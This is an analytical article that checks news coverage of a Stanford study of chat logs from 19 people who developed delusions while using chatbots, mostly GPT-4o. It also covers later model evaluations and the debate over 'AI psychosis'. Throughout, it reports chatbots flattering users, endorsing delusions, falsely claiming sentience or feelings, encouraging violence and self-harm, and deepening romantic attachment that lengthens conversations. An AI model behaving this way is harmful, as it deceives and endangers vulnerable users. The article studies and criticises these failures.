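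Small added that chatbots encouraged violence twice as often as they discouraged it. This matches the figures of 33.3% and 16.7%, or roughly 28 cases and 14. But both figures depend on the Gemini model's labels, and human raters confirmed only three in ten of its flags for each behaviour in the validation sample, so the true ratio could be well above or below two.

### Two-thirds, 70% or 80%

The "nearly two-thirds" in Singh's story is compatible with the higher figures. Singh described chatbots that "supported or validated users' statements", which fits the code for praise and encouragement, at 65.0% of chatbot messages. The 70% figure counts messages with any of the sycophancy codes, so it has to be at least as large. (The paper also has a 66.2%, but that is the rate at which chatbots acknowledged suicidal feelings.)

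It is harder to tell whether the total is over 70% or over 80%, because the appendix gives only a rate for each code, and the total depends on how often the codes occur together in one message. One possible reason for the gap is that the researchers grouped the codes inconsistently. The results text lists six codes in the group, including a chatbot's claim to understand the user as nobody else does, but the appendix puts that code under relationships, leaving five. That code applies to only 7.7% of chatbot messages, though, and those messages probably contain other flattery too, so moving it would change the total by a few points at most.

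The web summary gives the 70% figure and not the 80%, which makes 70% safer to quote. Moore and colleagues had the page up within days of the first news stories. The version that cites the published conference paper still gives 70% and 33.3%, omits 80% and 17%, and has no note about the discrepancies.

A less noticeable mistake in the paper also reached the press. The researchers call restating the user's words "the most common sycophantic code", at 36.3% of chatbot messages. But their next sentence gives 37.5% for attributing grand significance to the user, and praise is far more common than either. The web summary repeats the claim, then describes a separate pattern in which chatbots extrapolate from what users wrote and tell them they are unique. Harrison Dupré combined the two in Futurism, reporting that the most common kind of sycophancy was to restate an idea and inflate it into something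 momentous. The 36.3% figure is for plain paraphrase, and the code's definition excludes replies that add new content.

### "Nearly half" of what?

The New York Post and Entrepreneur gave figures that differed by a factor of three because they used different measures, both of which are in the paper. The Post, as reposted by Awesome Capital, reported delusional thinking in 15.5% of user messages. Small, writing in Entrepreneur, reported signs of delusions in nearly half of all messages.

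The 15.5% counts only user messages coded as delusional thinking, whereas the "more than 45%" counts messages from users and chatbots with any of eight codes, some of them broad. A user who asks "Do you feel angry?" is included in the 45%, because the codes for treating the chatbot as sentient or as a person cover questions that suggest it might have feelings. A message about a horoscope could also count towards the 45% but not the 15.5%, because astrology is listed as a mystical theme but specifically excluded from the definition of delusional thinking. Mystical themes appeared in 41.7% of chatbot messages on average, more than any other code in the group.

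Harrison Dupré correctly reported that the figure covers users and chatbots together, but described the messages as containing "delusional ideas contrary to shared reality", which fits only the narrower codes. Patriquin changed the finding more, opening the story in The Logic with the claim that chatbots showed signs of delusions in nearly half "of their conversations" with people who had reported harm. Further down, Patriquin wrote that chatbots expressed delusion in nearly half of the messages, and gave the example of a chatbot encouraging a user's belief in supernatural powers.

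Both versions attribute to chatbots a figure that includes users' messages. The closest published number for the behaviour in Patriquin's example is 29.4%, the average share of chatbot messages that endorsed or showed delusional thinking. No comparable number exists for conversations. The researchers labelled messages, and the conversations ranged from a few messages to more than 5,000, so a share of messages can't be converted into a share of conversations.

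### Fifteen people or nineteen

The researchers write in one passage that all 19 logs contained messages in which users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, but in their policy recommendations they write that 15 of the 19 participants did so. Both figures appear to be right. The appendix lists the proportion of participants with at least five messages under each code, which for users' romantic interest is .789, or 15 of 19. The other four presumably sent between one and four such messages.

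The stricter count is more informative because the model makes mistakes. Human raters confirmed 9 of its 12 flags for this code in the validation sample, so one or two flagged messages in a log of thousands could easily be false alarms. Small used 15, and Singh gave the same figure as "nearly 80 per cent". Patriquin wrote that all the participants expressed "kinship or romantic interest", which is also correct, since the paper reports friendly attachment for everyone.

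The same threshold may explain the confusion over sentience. According to the results text, the chatbot claimed feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient in all but one log, and the appendix gives the same figure, 18 of 19, for logs with at least five such messages. Harrison Dupré wrote that these claims were present "across all 19 conversations", meaning logs. The remaining log might contain a few such messages, in which case Futurism would be right if fewer than five were enough to count. A more likely source is a sentence in both the paper and the web summary, where Moore and colleagues write that every user saw a chatbot misrepresent "its sentience or ability". The words "or ability" make that statement true of all 19.

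None of these stories repeated another potentially confusing figure on this subject. In the web summary, participants assign personhood to the chatbot "47.9% of the time," but in the appendix the rate is 18.7% of user messages. The larger number is probably the estimated chance that at least one of three consecutive messages does this, since 1 − (1 − 0.187)³ is about 46%.

### Romance, odds and conversation length

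Daily.dev reported that chatbots were "7.4x more likely to express romantic interest after a user does so", and the researchers put it the same way. This cannot be literally true. Chatbots expressed romantic interest in about a fifth of all their messages, so by the paper's own method, the usual chance of at least one such message in any run of three is about 50%, and 7.4 times that would exceed 100%.

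The 7.4 is a ratio of odds, as the chart's caption explains. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1, and odds of 7.4 mean a probability of about 88%. For example, if the chatbot usually had a 50% chance of sending a romantic message within three messages, a ratio of 7.4 would mean that the chance rose to about 88% after a user's romantic message, which is less than double.

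Singh wrote that the chatbot suggested it had developed consciousness in about 20% of romantic exchanges. That figure appears to come from the 21.2% of all chatbot messages, romantic or not, that claimed or implied sentience. After a user sent a romantic message, the odds of such a chatbot message were 3.9 times the usual level, which implies a probability of about 80% within three messages.

Singh also wrote that romantic discussions often included delusional thinking by users. But the researchers found that the odds of a user sending a delusional message just after a romantic one were about 0.4 times the normal level. This doesn't mean romantic users were less deluded overall, because some believed they were in a relationship with a conscious being, and the code for delusional thinking excludes sexual role-play unless the user explicitly endorses a delusion.

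Singh and daily.dev reported that romantic conversations lasted about twice as long as others, but the researchers measured how much longer a conversation continued after a romantic message. Harrison Dupré quoted Moore describing this correctly, but also wrote that claims of sentience and intimacy "were found to double user engagement", presenting a correlation as a causal effect.

The researchers give two different figures for how much longer conversations lasted after a claim of sentience. In the results text, they write that these conversations lasted "more than 50% as long", presumably meaning more than 50% longer. In the chart caption, they write that conversations lasted more than twice as long after expressions of either sentience or romantic interest. Futurism's "double" matches the caption and what Moore said in the interview.

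### Which errors changed the findings

The differences between 70% and 80% for sycophancy and between 15 and 19 romantic participants don't matter in practice. With either set of figures, readers would correctly understand that these chatbots flattered users very often and that most of these users became attached to them.

The errors about violence matter more. The 33.3% figure means that chatbots encouraged violence twice as often as they discouraged it, the worst result in the study. Outlets that reported 17% or 10% made this look like an occasional lapse. The reporters who wrote 17% could hardly have known it was wrong, because the sentence they relied on is clear and only the chart contradicts it, so the researchers are responsible for that error. Human raters confirmed few of the model's flags for violence, so the true rate may be lower than 33.3%. That would justify reporting the figure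 with a warning, but none of the lower figures came from correcting for this.

Patriquin's "nearly half of their conversations" also changed the finding by presenting a loose count of messages from both sides as a measure of how often the chatbots themselves were delusional. The Logic's headline and the OECD monitor's entry changed a finding too, by applying "often" to self-harm, which chatbots encouraged after only about seven of the 69 suicidal messages. The researchers had published one consistent figure for self-harm, but not for violence.

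The New York Post made a different kind of mistake by pairing a chatbot's reply with the wrong user message. In its story, as Awesome Capital reposted it, a user writes "She told me to kill them I will try", and the chatbot replies about burning people "as retribution incarnate". The researchers quote the user's line as an example of the 82 messages with violent thoughts. The chatbot was replying to a different message, a threat to kill people at an AI company. The real exchange is no less disturbing, but the Post's version makes it look as though the chatbot was answering someone who had just said he was under orders to kill.

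## Did the study name the chatbots involved?

Yes, Moore and colleagues name the chatbots, but only in the body of the paper. They report in the results section that 81.0% of the chats were with GPT-4o and 11.8% with GPT-5, two OpenAI models that people used through ChatGPT. They could not estimate which model nine of the 19 participants had used, so the percentages cover only part of the evidence. They name no product in the abstract and refer only to "LLM chatbots" in the summary on their project page.

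### Where the 81% comes from

Ten participants sent ChatGPT's official export, a structured JSON file that records details such as each message's time and model. The other nine sent PDF, Word or HTML files, which mostly lacked these details. The 81.0% figure is a share of only the messages that came with a model name.

The paper's table of participants lists a model for eleven logs and none for eight, although the text gives the number without a model as nine. The researchers may have counted every log that wasn't a JSON file, forgetting that they had identified the model from the one HTML file.

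The eight unidentified logs together contain only 22,589 messages, or 5.8% of the total, and include all five single-conversation logs. Even if none of these chats were with GPT-4o, that model would still account for about three-quarters of the messages in the study.

But those eight people are 42% of the 19 participants, and the study's per-participant averages count everyone equally, however short their logs. Unidentified chatbots therefore account for 42% of the weight in a figure such as the 65.0% for praise, so that figure is not a rate for GPT-4o.

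GPT-4o and GPT-5 together account for 92.8% of the labelled messages. Older OpenAI models probably account for much of the rest. Five of the logs span more than 800 days, and the team stopped collecting logs in January 2026. Those five must therefore begin in 2023 or earlier, before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

*DelusionEval*, the August follow-up by Moore and colleagues, splits the same collection of logs differently, into 89.5% GPT-4o and 10.5% GPT-5, with no other or unidentified models. Dropping the other models from the March figures would give about 87% and 13%, which doesn't quite explain the difference. Of the excerpts the team replayed to newer models, 63.7% are listed as GPT-4o and 26.4% as unknown. The unknown share is larger there probably because the team took at most 50 excerpts for each behaviour, which stopped the longest logs from dominating.

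### What reporters told their readers

| Report | Description of the chatbots | Comparison with the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Small, Entrepreneur | The study did not specify the platforms | Wrong, though true of the abstract and web summary |
| New York Post, via Awesome Capital | Most participants used ChatGPT, "including its latest, GPT-5" | Right about ChatGPT (at least 11 of 19), wrong about "latest" |
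| Patriquin, The Logic | "Chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT" | Right, but gives no idea of ChatGPT's share |
| OECD incident monitor | "AI chatbots, including ChatGPT" | The same |
| Singh, Business Standard | Mostly GPT-4o, with some GPT-5 | Right for the labelled messages |
| Harrison Dupré, Futurism | "Primarily" ChatGPT, with GPT-4o in the "vast majority" of logs | Right for the labelled messages; GPT-4o was the main model in 10 of 19 logs |

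Small was the only one of these reporters to say that the researchers had not identified the platforms. All the figures in Small's story also appear in the project's web summary, so Small may have relied on that and not read the paper's results section. The mistake matters because Small told Entrepreneur's readers that "AI chatbots" in general had behaved badly, when every log with a known model came from one company's product.

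The headlines were just as general. The Financial Times used "AI chatbots often validate delusions and suicidal thoughts, study finds", according to the list of media coverage kept by Stanford's research group. None of the outlets in the table named ChatGPT in its headline either. Patriquin's "including" is accurate, but a reader could easily picture an even mix of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and others.

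The New York Post made the opposite mistake, tying the findings too closely to OpenAI's current product. By the time its story appeared on 18 March, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March and GPT-5.4 on 5 March (The Next Web, *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 sets new records on professional benchmarks*, 2026). The Post may have meant GPT-5 as a family name, but the paper's label refers to the original model. The survey had closed in January, so no participant could have submitted a chat with either of the March models.

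Harrison Dupré gave the fullest account, reporting that there was too little data to compare models and that GPT-5 had shown the same problems. But the article concluded that AI delusions "aren't an issue relegated to one specific chatbot". The logs support this only if "chatbot" means model, because GPT-4o and GPT-5 are both ChatGPT models.

### Why the logs cannot rank chatbots

ChatGPT's dominance of the sample does not show that it is more dangerous than its rivals, because the sample would probably look like this even if all chatbots were equally risky. ChatGPT has an enormous number of users. The team sought volunteers through a Bloomberg feature about ChatGPT, which people who had spiralled with another product had less reason to read. The team also read exact model names from ChatGPT's own files, so the chatbot would probably have gone unidentified if a participant had used Gemini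 or a companion chatbot.

In the same Futurism article, Harrison Dupré describes one such case, a man who fell into a life-altering psychosis after a delusional spiral with Meta AI. To compare products, researchers would need to know how many people used each one, for how long, and how many came to harm. Nobody has those figures for the population these 19 volunteers came from.

GPT-4o and GPT-5 are also hard to compare. "We do not have enough data to conclude any differences," Moore and colleagues write. Only one participant used mostly GPT-5, and that person's log probably contains about two-fifths of all the GPT-5 messages in the study. GPT-4o had also been available for far longer. Anyone who switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in the middle of a spiral brought beliefs formed earlier, so the two models were not responding to similar conversations.

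The paper also uses the single label "GPT-4o" for every version of that model. OpenAI changed the model several times, and a version it released in 2025 became notorious for flattering users.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The paper came out about a month after the announcement, so it cannot have prompted the decision. Singh wrote that OpenAI discontinued the model "after safety concerns", and Harrison Dupré wrote that it did so after an outcry. Safety concerns, including lawsuits, had come before the announcement, but OpenAI gave a different reason. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models now offered what people had liked about it.

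OpenAI had already withdrawn GPT-4o once, when it launched GPT-5, and then restored it because some paying subscribers preferred its "conversational style and warmth". OpenAI did not mention delusions in the announcement. It may still have had reasons other than the one it stated, since a company facing lawsuits over a model has good reason not to cite safety when withdrawing it.

OpenAI removed the original GPT-5 from ChatGPT on the same day, so both models the study identified were gone from ordinary ChatGPT accounts when reporters covered it in March. Calling GPT-4o "discontinued" was still slightly too strong. According to OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could use it in customised chatbots until 3 April. Developers could still use it through the API, which lets other software send text to a model directly.

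According to the same help page, old conversations continue with a newer model, GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4. Someone deep in a delusional conversation with GPT-4o could therefore return to it and get a reply from the newer model, with GPT-4o's earlier messages still on the screen. Whether the newer models are safer depends partly on how they respond to such a history.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI did not answer Patriquin before publication but did respond to the Financial Times. According to Singh, the company objected that the researchers had studied a small group of people selected because they had reported harm or delusions, and that the results did not reflect typical use or the performance of its newest models.

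Moore and colleagues acknowledge the first point, but it doesn't change what the chatbots wrote to these 19 people, one of whom died. Atypical use of ChatGPT can also involve many people. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of possible psychosis or mania, which would be about 630,000 of the 900 million users it also cites. Many of those 630,000 would presumably have been ill without ChatGPT, though, and the definition is broad.

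The objection about newer models is harder to judge from the Stanford paper. Moore and colleagues observed that GPT-5 "continues to exhibit sycophancy and delusions", which counts against any claim that OpenAI had solved the problem by replacing GPT-4o. But OpenAI had released several models since GPT-5, and the researchers had no separate results for them. Singh's account includes no evidence from OpenAI that these later models were better, though other researchers supplied some a month later.

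### How newer models did

Nicholls and colleagues, from the City University of New York and King's College London, posted their test in April. One of them played "Lee", an invented man who was depressed, withdrawn and increasingly sure that reality was a computer simulation. They drew on published cases and consulted psychiatrists who had treated similar patients. Over 116 turns with GPT-5 Instant in the ordinary ChatGPT interface, Lee's beliefs grew into delusions. The chatbot took the name "Anima", claimed to be becoming conscious and helped Lee keep a log of evidence.

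The researchers then sent further messages from Lee to five models through the API. They tested each model with no history, with the first 50 turns of this conversation, and with all 116, presenting the chatbot's side as though the model had written it. Human raters scored the replies for risk and safety. GPT-4o, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and Google's Gemini 3 Pro did badly and tended to get worse with more history. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Instant did well and responded to the longer history with stronger safety measures.

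404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that when Lee described a malevolent being in the mirror, GPT-4o suggested contacting a paranormal investigator. In another example, Lee asked for help with a letter telling his family about the simulation. GPT-5.2 declined to present the simulation as real and instead offered a letter saying that his thoughts had become frightening and that he needed help.

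This supports both the Stanford observation and OpenAI's reply. In September 2025, GPT-5 Instant went along with Lee for 116 turns, so GPT-5 could still feed a delusion. GPT-5.2, released that December, mostly resisted when given the same conversation. Treating "GPT-5" as one product hides this improvement within the series.

The test used one invented patient, though, and it ran the original May 2024 version of GPT-4o, not the notorious 2025 one. 404 Media misreported this point by describing GPT-5 as "highly sycophantic".

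In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues used excerpts from real users' logs instead. The table gives the share of replies in which each model showed three of the behaviours.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed or implied sentience | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 85.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 18.1% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
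| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.4 was available when OpenAI replied, and on this evidence the company was right that the March results did not describe that model. But the improvement was not steady, since GPT-4o endorsed delusions twice as often as its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo.

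The researchers advise against comparing different companies' models, because the models were released at different times. Still, the results resemble those of the CUNY and King's test, with newer GPT and Claude models endorsing delusions less often than GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok. The results don't support a single ranking, since Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, endorsed fewer delusions than Claude Opus 4.7 but was by far the worst in the table at discouraging self-harm.

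The two tests gave different results for long conversations. GPT-5.2 became more careful as Lee's history grew, but GPT-5.4 became somewhat less careful when tested on real logs. Each additional 100 messages of history raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviours by about four percentage points and lowered its rate of discouraging harm by about the same amount. This may be because Lee's later messages were written to be alarming, whereas real users often mention a delusion in passing. The result from real logs is more worrying for people who talk to a chatbot for months.

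Both tests also ran through the API, while the Stanford participants whose models are known used ChatGPT itself. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), by Peter Kirgis and colleagues, compared the API with the chat interface in an audit of 56 conversations, each 20 turns long. One rater found that GPT-5 in the chat interface "both redirected the user and reinforced its delusion in one sentence". Another found that GPT-5 through the API consistently challenged false claims, but often after a short remark that seemed to validate them. Samuel Paech worked on both this audit and the Stanford study.

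### Who paid for the research

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had supported the research by providing access to its tools, but did not necessarily agree with the conclusions. The paper's acknowledgements also list API credits from Google and a gift from OpenAI, with no amount stated. Not all the funding came from AI companies, since Moore also held a fellowship from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI. Of the news reports in the first table, only Singh's mentioned OpenAI's support, and only in the company's reply.

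OpenAI and Google also supported *DelusionEval*, where the possible conflict of interest is more direct. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 judged all the replies, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored very well. GPT-5.1 gave GPT-4o poor marks, so its scores did not simply favour OpenAI, and the human raters in the CUNY and King's test also preferred OpenAI's newer model to GPT-4o. But GPT-5.1 might still overrate GPT-5.4, a closely related model with a similar writing style. The team could check this by having people or another company's model score the same replies.

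## What did the study add to the dispute over "AI psychosis"?

Hardly anyone disputes that some people have become delusional during weeks of talking to a chatbot, but people disagree about what would have happened to them without it. Chatbots may cause delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well, or they may worsen an existing illness or vulnerability. A third possibility is that these people would have become ill anyway and the chatbot only supplied the theme of their delusions, as radio and television did for earlier patients. In that case, making chatbots less agreeable would not prevent the illness.

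John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, and two co-authors have sorted cases by the part the chatbot plays. Torous gives examples in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026). The chatbot is the "object" of the delusion when a person who is developing schizophrenia comes to believe that it has supernatural powers, and the illness would probably continue without it. It is an "amplifier" for a patient who was managing a mental illness well until a fake romance with a chatbot kept them up all night and away from other people. It is a "catalyst" only if the person was otherwise unlikely to become ill. It is a "co-author" when it helps to build a story that leads to risky action, as with a British teenager who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the queen.

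A chatbot can have more than one of these roles in the same person's case. Some users in the Stanford logs believed that their chatbot was conscious, which makes the chatbot the object of the delusion. The researchers did not have these users' medical histories, so they could not tell whether it was also an amplifier or a catalyst.

### What evidence would settle it

| If the chatbot... | People with no known vulnerability | Order of events | After the person stops using it |
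|---|---|---|---|
| causes delusions | become delusional more often than similar people who don't use it | Heavy use, then the first symptoms | Symptoms usually ease |
| worsens a vulnerability | are rarely affected | Risk factors or mild symptoms, then heavy use, then a decline | Symptoms ease, but the underlying illness remains |
| only provides the theme | become ill no more often than anyone else | No consistent order | The illness continues, perhaps with a new theme |

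Moore and colleagues could check almost none of this from chat logs. Clinicians have medical records and can sometimes rule out an explanation. In *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026) describe a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He began spending most evenings with a chatbot only after doctors had diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and started treatment, so chatbot use on that scale cannot have started the illness. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) attribute the mania of a man in his thirties to drugs. His chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradict medical advice.

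*Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) describes another published case, which comes closer to a test. The patient relapsed after going back to the chatbot, but had also stopped taking antipsychotic drugs, which could explain the relapse on its own.

A convincing answer would require following many people, starting before any of them fell ill, and recording their sleep, drug use, family history and conversations. A company could also introduce a new safeguard for a random half of its users and see whether fewer of them ended up in crisis than in the other half.

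### Why the authors wrote "AI delusions"

Moore and colleagues chose "AI delusions" because it names a symptom, not a diagnosis. The term also fits their evidence, because a reader can find an implausible belief in a chat log but would struggle to find a hallucination or judge whether the writer can still hold down a job. Some psychiatrists favour similar wording because people with these delusions often lack the other symptoms of a psychotic disorder. In *Playing with the dials of belief* (2026), Morrin, Deeley and Pollak use "AI-associated delusions" for fixed false beliefs that a person and a chatbot build up together.

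The word "associated" leaves the question of cause open, but the Stanford researchers are less consistent about cause. They write that their work shows only correlations, yet in their introduction they refer to the power of AI tools to "induce states of delusion in human users". Moore also co-authored the interview study with "AI-Induced Delusional Spirals" in its title.

Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, give the fullest argument against the popular label. They study mental illness through patients' experience, and they mainly object that "AI psychosis" groups together people who may have different illnesses. Someone with schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease may be convinced that the neighbours are spying on them, but these illnesses need different treatments. People with delusions about AI may have no more in common than these patients do. One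 published definition of AI psychosis covers any psychiatric symptom that gets worse after heavy chatbot use, which would include an anxious person's insomnia.

Nielsen and Osler grant that "AI-induced psychosis" may at first seem more precise, but object that it implies a simple causal link. At worst, they write, it is like speaking of "job loss psychosis". They accept that a striking phrase can pressure companies to make their products safer. They also point out that psychiatrists have trouble separating delusions from religious belief, superstition and conspiracy theories. The Stanford team's term, "delusions", has the same problem, because the team's coders had to judge from a few messages how implausible a belief was.

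### Who drives the beliefs forward

In its March story, MIT Technology Review objected that the logs do not show whether a delusion starts with the person or the chatbot. Ashish Mehta, one of the Stanford researchers, gave the example of a would-be mathematician whose chatbot supported a supposedly groundbreaking theory. Readers might disagree about whether the delusion began with the user's idea or the chatbot's endorsement, and they could not know whether the user would have dropped the theory if the chatbot had called it nonsense.

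Mehta and colleagues therefore asked only whether one side's delusional messages help predict the other's later ones, a relationship economists call Granger causality. Their follow-up paper, first posted in April, used 390,447 messages from the same 19 people, with each message labelled as endorsing a delusion or not.

In their model, each delusional message gives later messages a push that fades with every turn. With H for the human and C for the chatbot, the model can be written as

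log-odds(user's message is delusional) = α_H + β_CH × z_CH + β_HH × z_HH

log-odds(chatbot's message is delusional) = α_C + β_HC × z_HC + β_CC × z_CC

where α is a baseline, z is what remains of all the earlier pushes along one path, and β is the strength of that path. For example, z_CH adds up the fading pushes from the chatbot's delusional messages to the user. The baselines and strengths can differ between participants.

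| Influence | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Average effect on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The model fitted much worse without the path from chatbot to user (χ² = 2,988 with 3 degrees of freedom). With so many messages, even a weak influence would be statistically significant, so the last column is a better guide to the size of the influence. On average, the chatbot's earlier messages raised the odds of a delusional message from the user by a factor of about 1.5, about the same as the user's own earlier messages did.

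The chatbot's influence on itself was much larger, roughly tripling the odds on average. It raised the odds more than sevenfold in about a quarter of chatbot messages, while users' influence on themselves did so in only 2.8% of user messages. Yet the two kinds of self-influence have similar strengths and half-lives. Much of the difference probably arises because the chatbots wrote more than twice as many delusional messages as the users did, so the effects accumulated before they could fade.

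Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going, which shifts some of the blame away from sycophancy. A chatbot that agrees with its user should express fewer delusions when the user does, but one that stays consistent with its own earlier messages may keep expressing them. The researchers therefore recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing a delusion, as well as whether it avoids endorsing one.

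The study's labels are a weakness. In the validation sample, human raters confirmed only 67% of the user messages that the Gemini model had marked as delusional. Gemini also saw the three preceding messages when it judged each one. If a chatbot had just announced a cosmic discovery, Gemini may have been more likely to label the user's next message delusional, which would look in the results as if the chatbot had influenced the user. The user and chatbot may also have stayed on the same subject for a while without either persuading the other.

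The model predicts the next message, not whether someone becomes ill. The analysis also starts with the first logged message, and the user may already have been unwell for months by then.

### How far the logs support a causal role

Still, much in the logs is what we would expect if chatbots help cause delusions. The chatbots wrote 54% of the messages in the follow-up but 68% of the delusional ones. They seem to have done more than passively receive people's beliefs, although their replies also tend to be longer and so have more room for a delusional sentence. The chatbots also agreed with their users constantly, and Moore and colleagues cite a manual on cognitive therapy for psychosis according to which uncritical agreement can turn an exaggerated idea into a delusion.

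Chatbots' claims of sentience distinguish them even more clearly from older technology. Torous can tell a patient that the television isn't talking to them, but a chatbot does reply, and the ones in these logs often claimed to have feelings. From reading the logs, Moore and colleagues concluded that users' belief in a chatbot's sentience led to other delusions, such as the idea that a conscious AI was helping them make fantastic discoveries.

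Conversations also went on much longer after romantic messages. If intimacy kept people talking, it gave the chatbot more chances to reinforce a delusion and left less time for sleep and for friends who might have objected. Mehta and colleagues suggest how this could make someone ill. Many healthy people hold a few delusional ideas, and patients differ in how preoccupied, convinced and distressed they are. A chatbot that keeps returning to an idea could increase preoccupation and conviction.

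But the same logs are also consistent with other explanations. A person who is becoming manic may sleep little and write a great deal, so very long conversations could be an early symptom. Loneliness could lead someone both to flirt with a chatbot and to lose touch with reality. And because all 19 participants had delusions, the researchers could not test whether people whose chatbots flattered them less were more likely to stay well. It is also uncertain whether chatbots would help by contradicting delusions, since Mehta and colleagues note that this often doesn't work.

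Nielsen and Osler also argue that if chatbots could make healthy people psychotic, we might expect far more cases, given how many people use them. This is evidence against a common effect, but it doesn't rule out a rare one. If ChatGPT made one user in 100,000 psychotic, that would be 9,000 of its 900 million weekly users, but doctors at any one hospital would hardly notice.

The Stanford study found that the chatbot kept adding to the delusions in these 19 cases, which makes it harder to argue that it only gave them a theme. The more natural reading is that it amplified them. The logs provide very little evidence about whether any of the 19 people would have stayed well without it.

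### How psychiatrists and other researchers used the study

Hamilton Morrin and colleagues published their Lancet Psychiatry review shortly before the Stanford preprint appeared, so they had to rely on 20 cases from news reports. According to Nielsen and Osler, the delusions in those cases fell into three groups: spiritual or messianic missions, belief in a sentient or godlike AI, and romantic attachment. The Stanford team found all three in its logs, along with pseudoscientific theories. Some of its participants had already been in the news, so this confirmation is only partly independent.

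Morrin's team described an "epistemic drift", in which users gradually lose confidence in what other people accept as real. In an earlier version of their work, they left open whether a chatbot could cause lasting psychosis "in somebody with no history and without excessive risk factors". In *Delusions by design?*, an abstract from July, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) still write only that chatbots appear to "amplify psychotic thinking".

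In a June review co-written with Morrin, Augustin and colleagues rely heavily on the Stanford study. They propose an "amplification spiral", in which a chatbot copies the user's way of writing, builds on the user's personal history and ideas, and agrees with the result. They list the Stanford findings as "empirical support" for this model. But they call the model a hypothesis, and write that no reported case has established that AI use caused a delusion.

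The Stanford study gives Augustin and colleagues less support than it appears to. For the second step of their theory, they cite chatbots that rephrased a user's idea and then inflated it. Moore and colleagues describe this as a pattern they noticed while reading, and don't report how often it happened. Augustin and colleagues also took the phrase "amplification spiral" from the Human Line Project, which had referred most of the Stanford participants, so the theory's name and much of the evidence for it came from the same group.

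Nielsen and Osler do not cite the study. They posted their paper in late May, two months after the Stanford preprint, and wrote that there was "no systematic empirical research in this domain", only anecdotes, case reports and commentaries. That was a fair description of research on how many people are affected, but the Stanford team had by then coded hundreds of thousands of messages using a published method.

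Their main argument is that AI psychosis is "old wine in new bottles", because technology changes the content of delusions more than their form. In 1810, a doctor described James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him. Carlbring and Andersson had made a similar case in *AI psychosis is not a new threat* (2025), five months before the Stanford paper. They noted that people with psychosis have long worked books, films and music into their delusions, but warned that chatbots may reinforce psychotic thinking by agreeing too readily.

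Nielsen and Osler also believe chatbots may have a new effect. A person losing touch with others would normally feel isolated, but a chatbot that seems to share their world can hide their isolation from them. Nielsen and Osler call the result "existential drift" and admit the idea is speculative. They could have drawn examples from the Stanford logs, such as the user who pasted the same ritual text into one conversation after another to preserve the chatbot's personality.

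Evidence from patients was still scarce in the summer. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, from August, found seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on simulated users.

However, some psychologists were already reporting patients who were developing distorted thinking or delusions in connection with chatbots. In a survey that the American Psychological Association (APA) released in June, 15% of psychologists said they had such patients. "Distorted thinking" is much broader than psychosis, and a psychologist could answer yes on the basis of one patient. In September, the APA's magazine ran *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (2026). The headline puts the popular term in quotation marks, but the line below it refers to "AI-induced psychological harm" without them, so the APA was more cautious about the diagnosis than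 about the cause.

### The Vanderbilt patients

On 7 October, JAMA Psychiatry published *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* by Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), the largest clinical study mentioned here. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee had noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI. Torous had expected a wave of such patients in Boston too, but told the Harvard Gazette in April that it never came.

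The Vanderbilt team searched for AI-related words in the notes of 215,712 patients who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. After keeping only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and reading their notes, the team was left with 73 people. For 28 of them, or 0.013% of all the patients, the notes described chatbot use that made psychosis worse. Another 28 had delusions involving AI but no recorded chatbot use, which shows that AI can provide the theme for an illness without any conversation. The other 17 had used AI for ordinary purposes, such as finding recipes.

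Of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 8 of the 28 who only had delusions about AI and 3 of the 17 ordinary users. The 61% is a share of the patients whose psychosis had worsened, not the rate of AI psychosis among first-episode patients. It also doesn't show that most of the 28 had been healthy, since 25 had a history of taking psychiatric medication and 16 had previously been in a psychiatric hospital.

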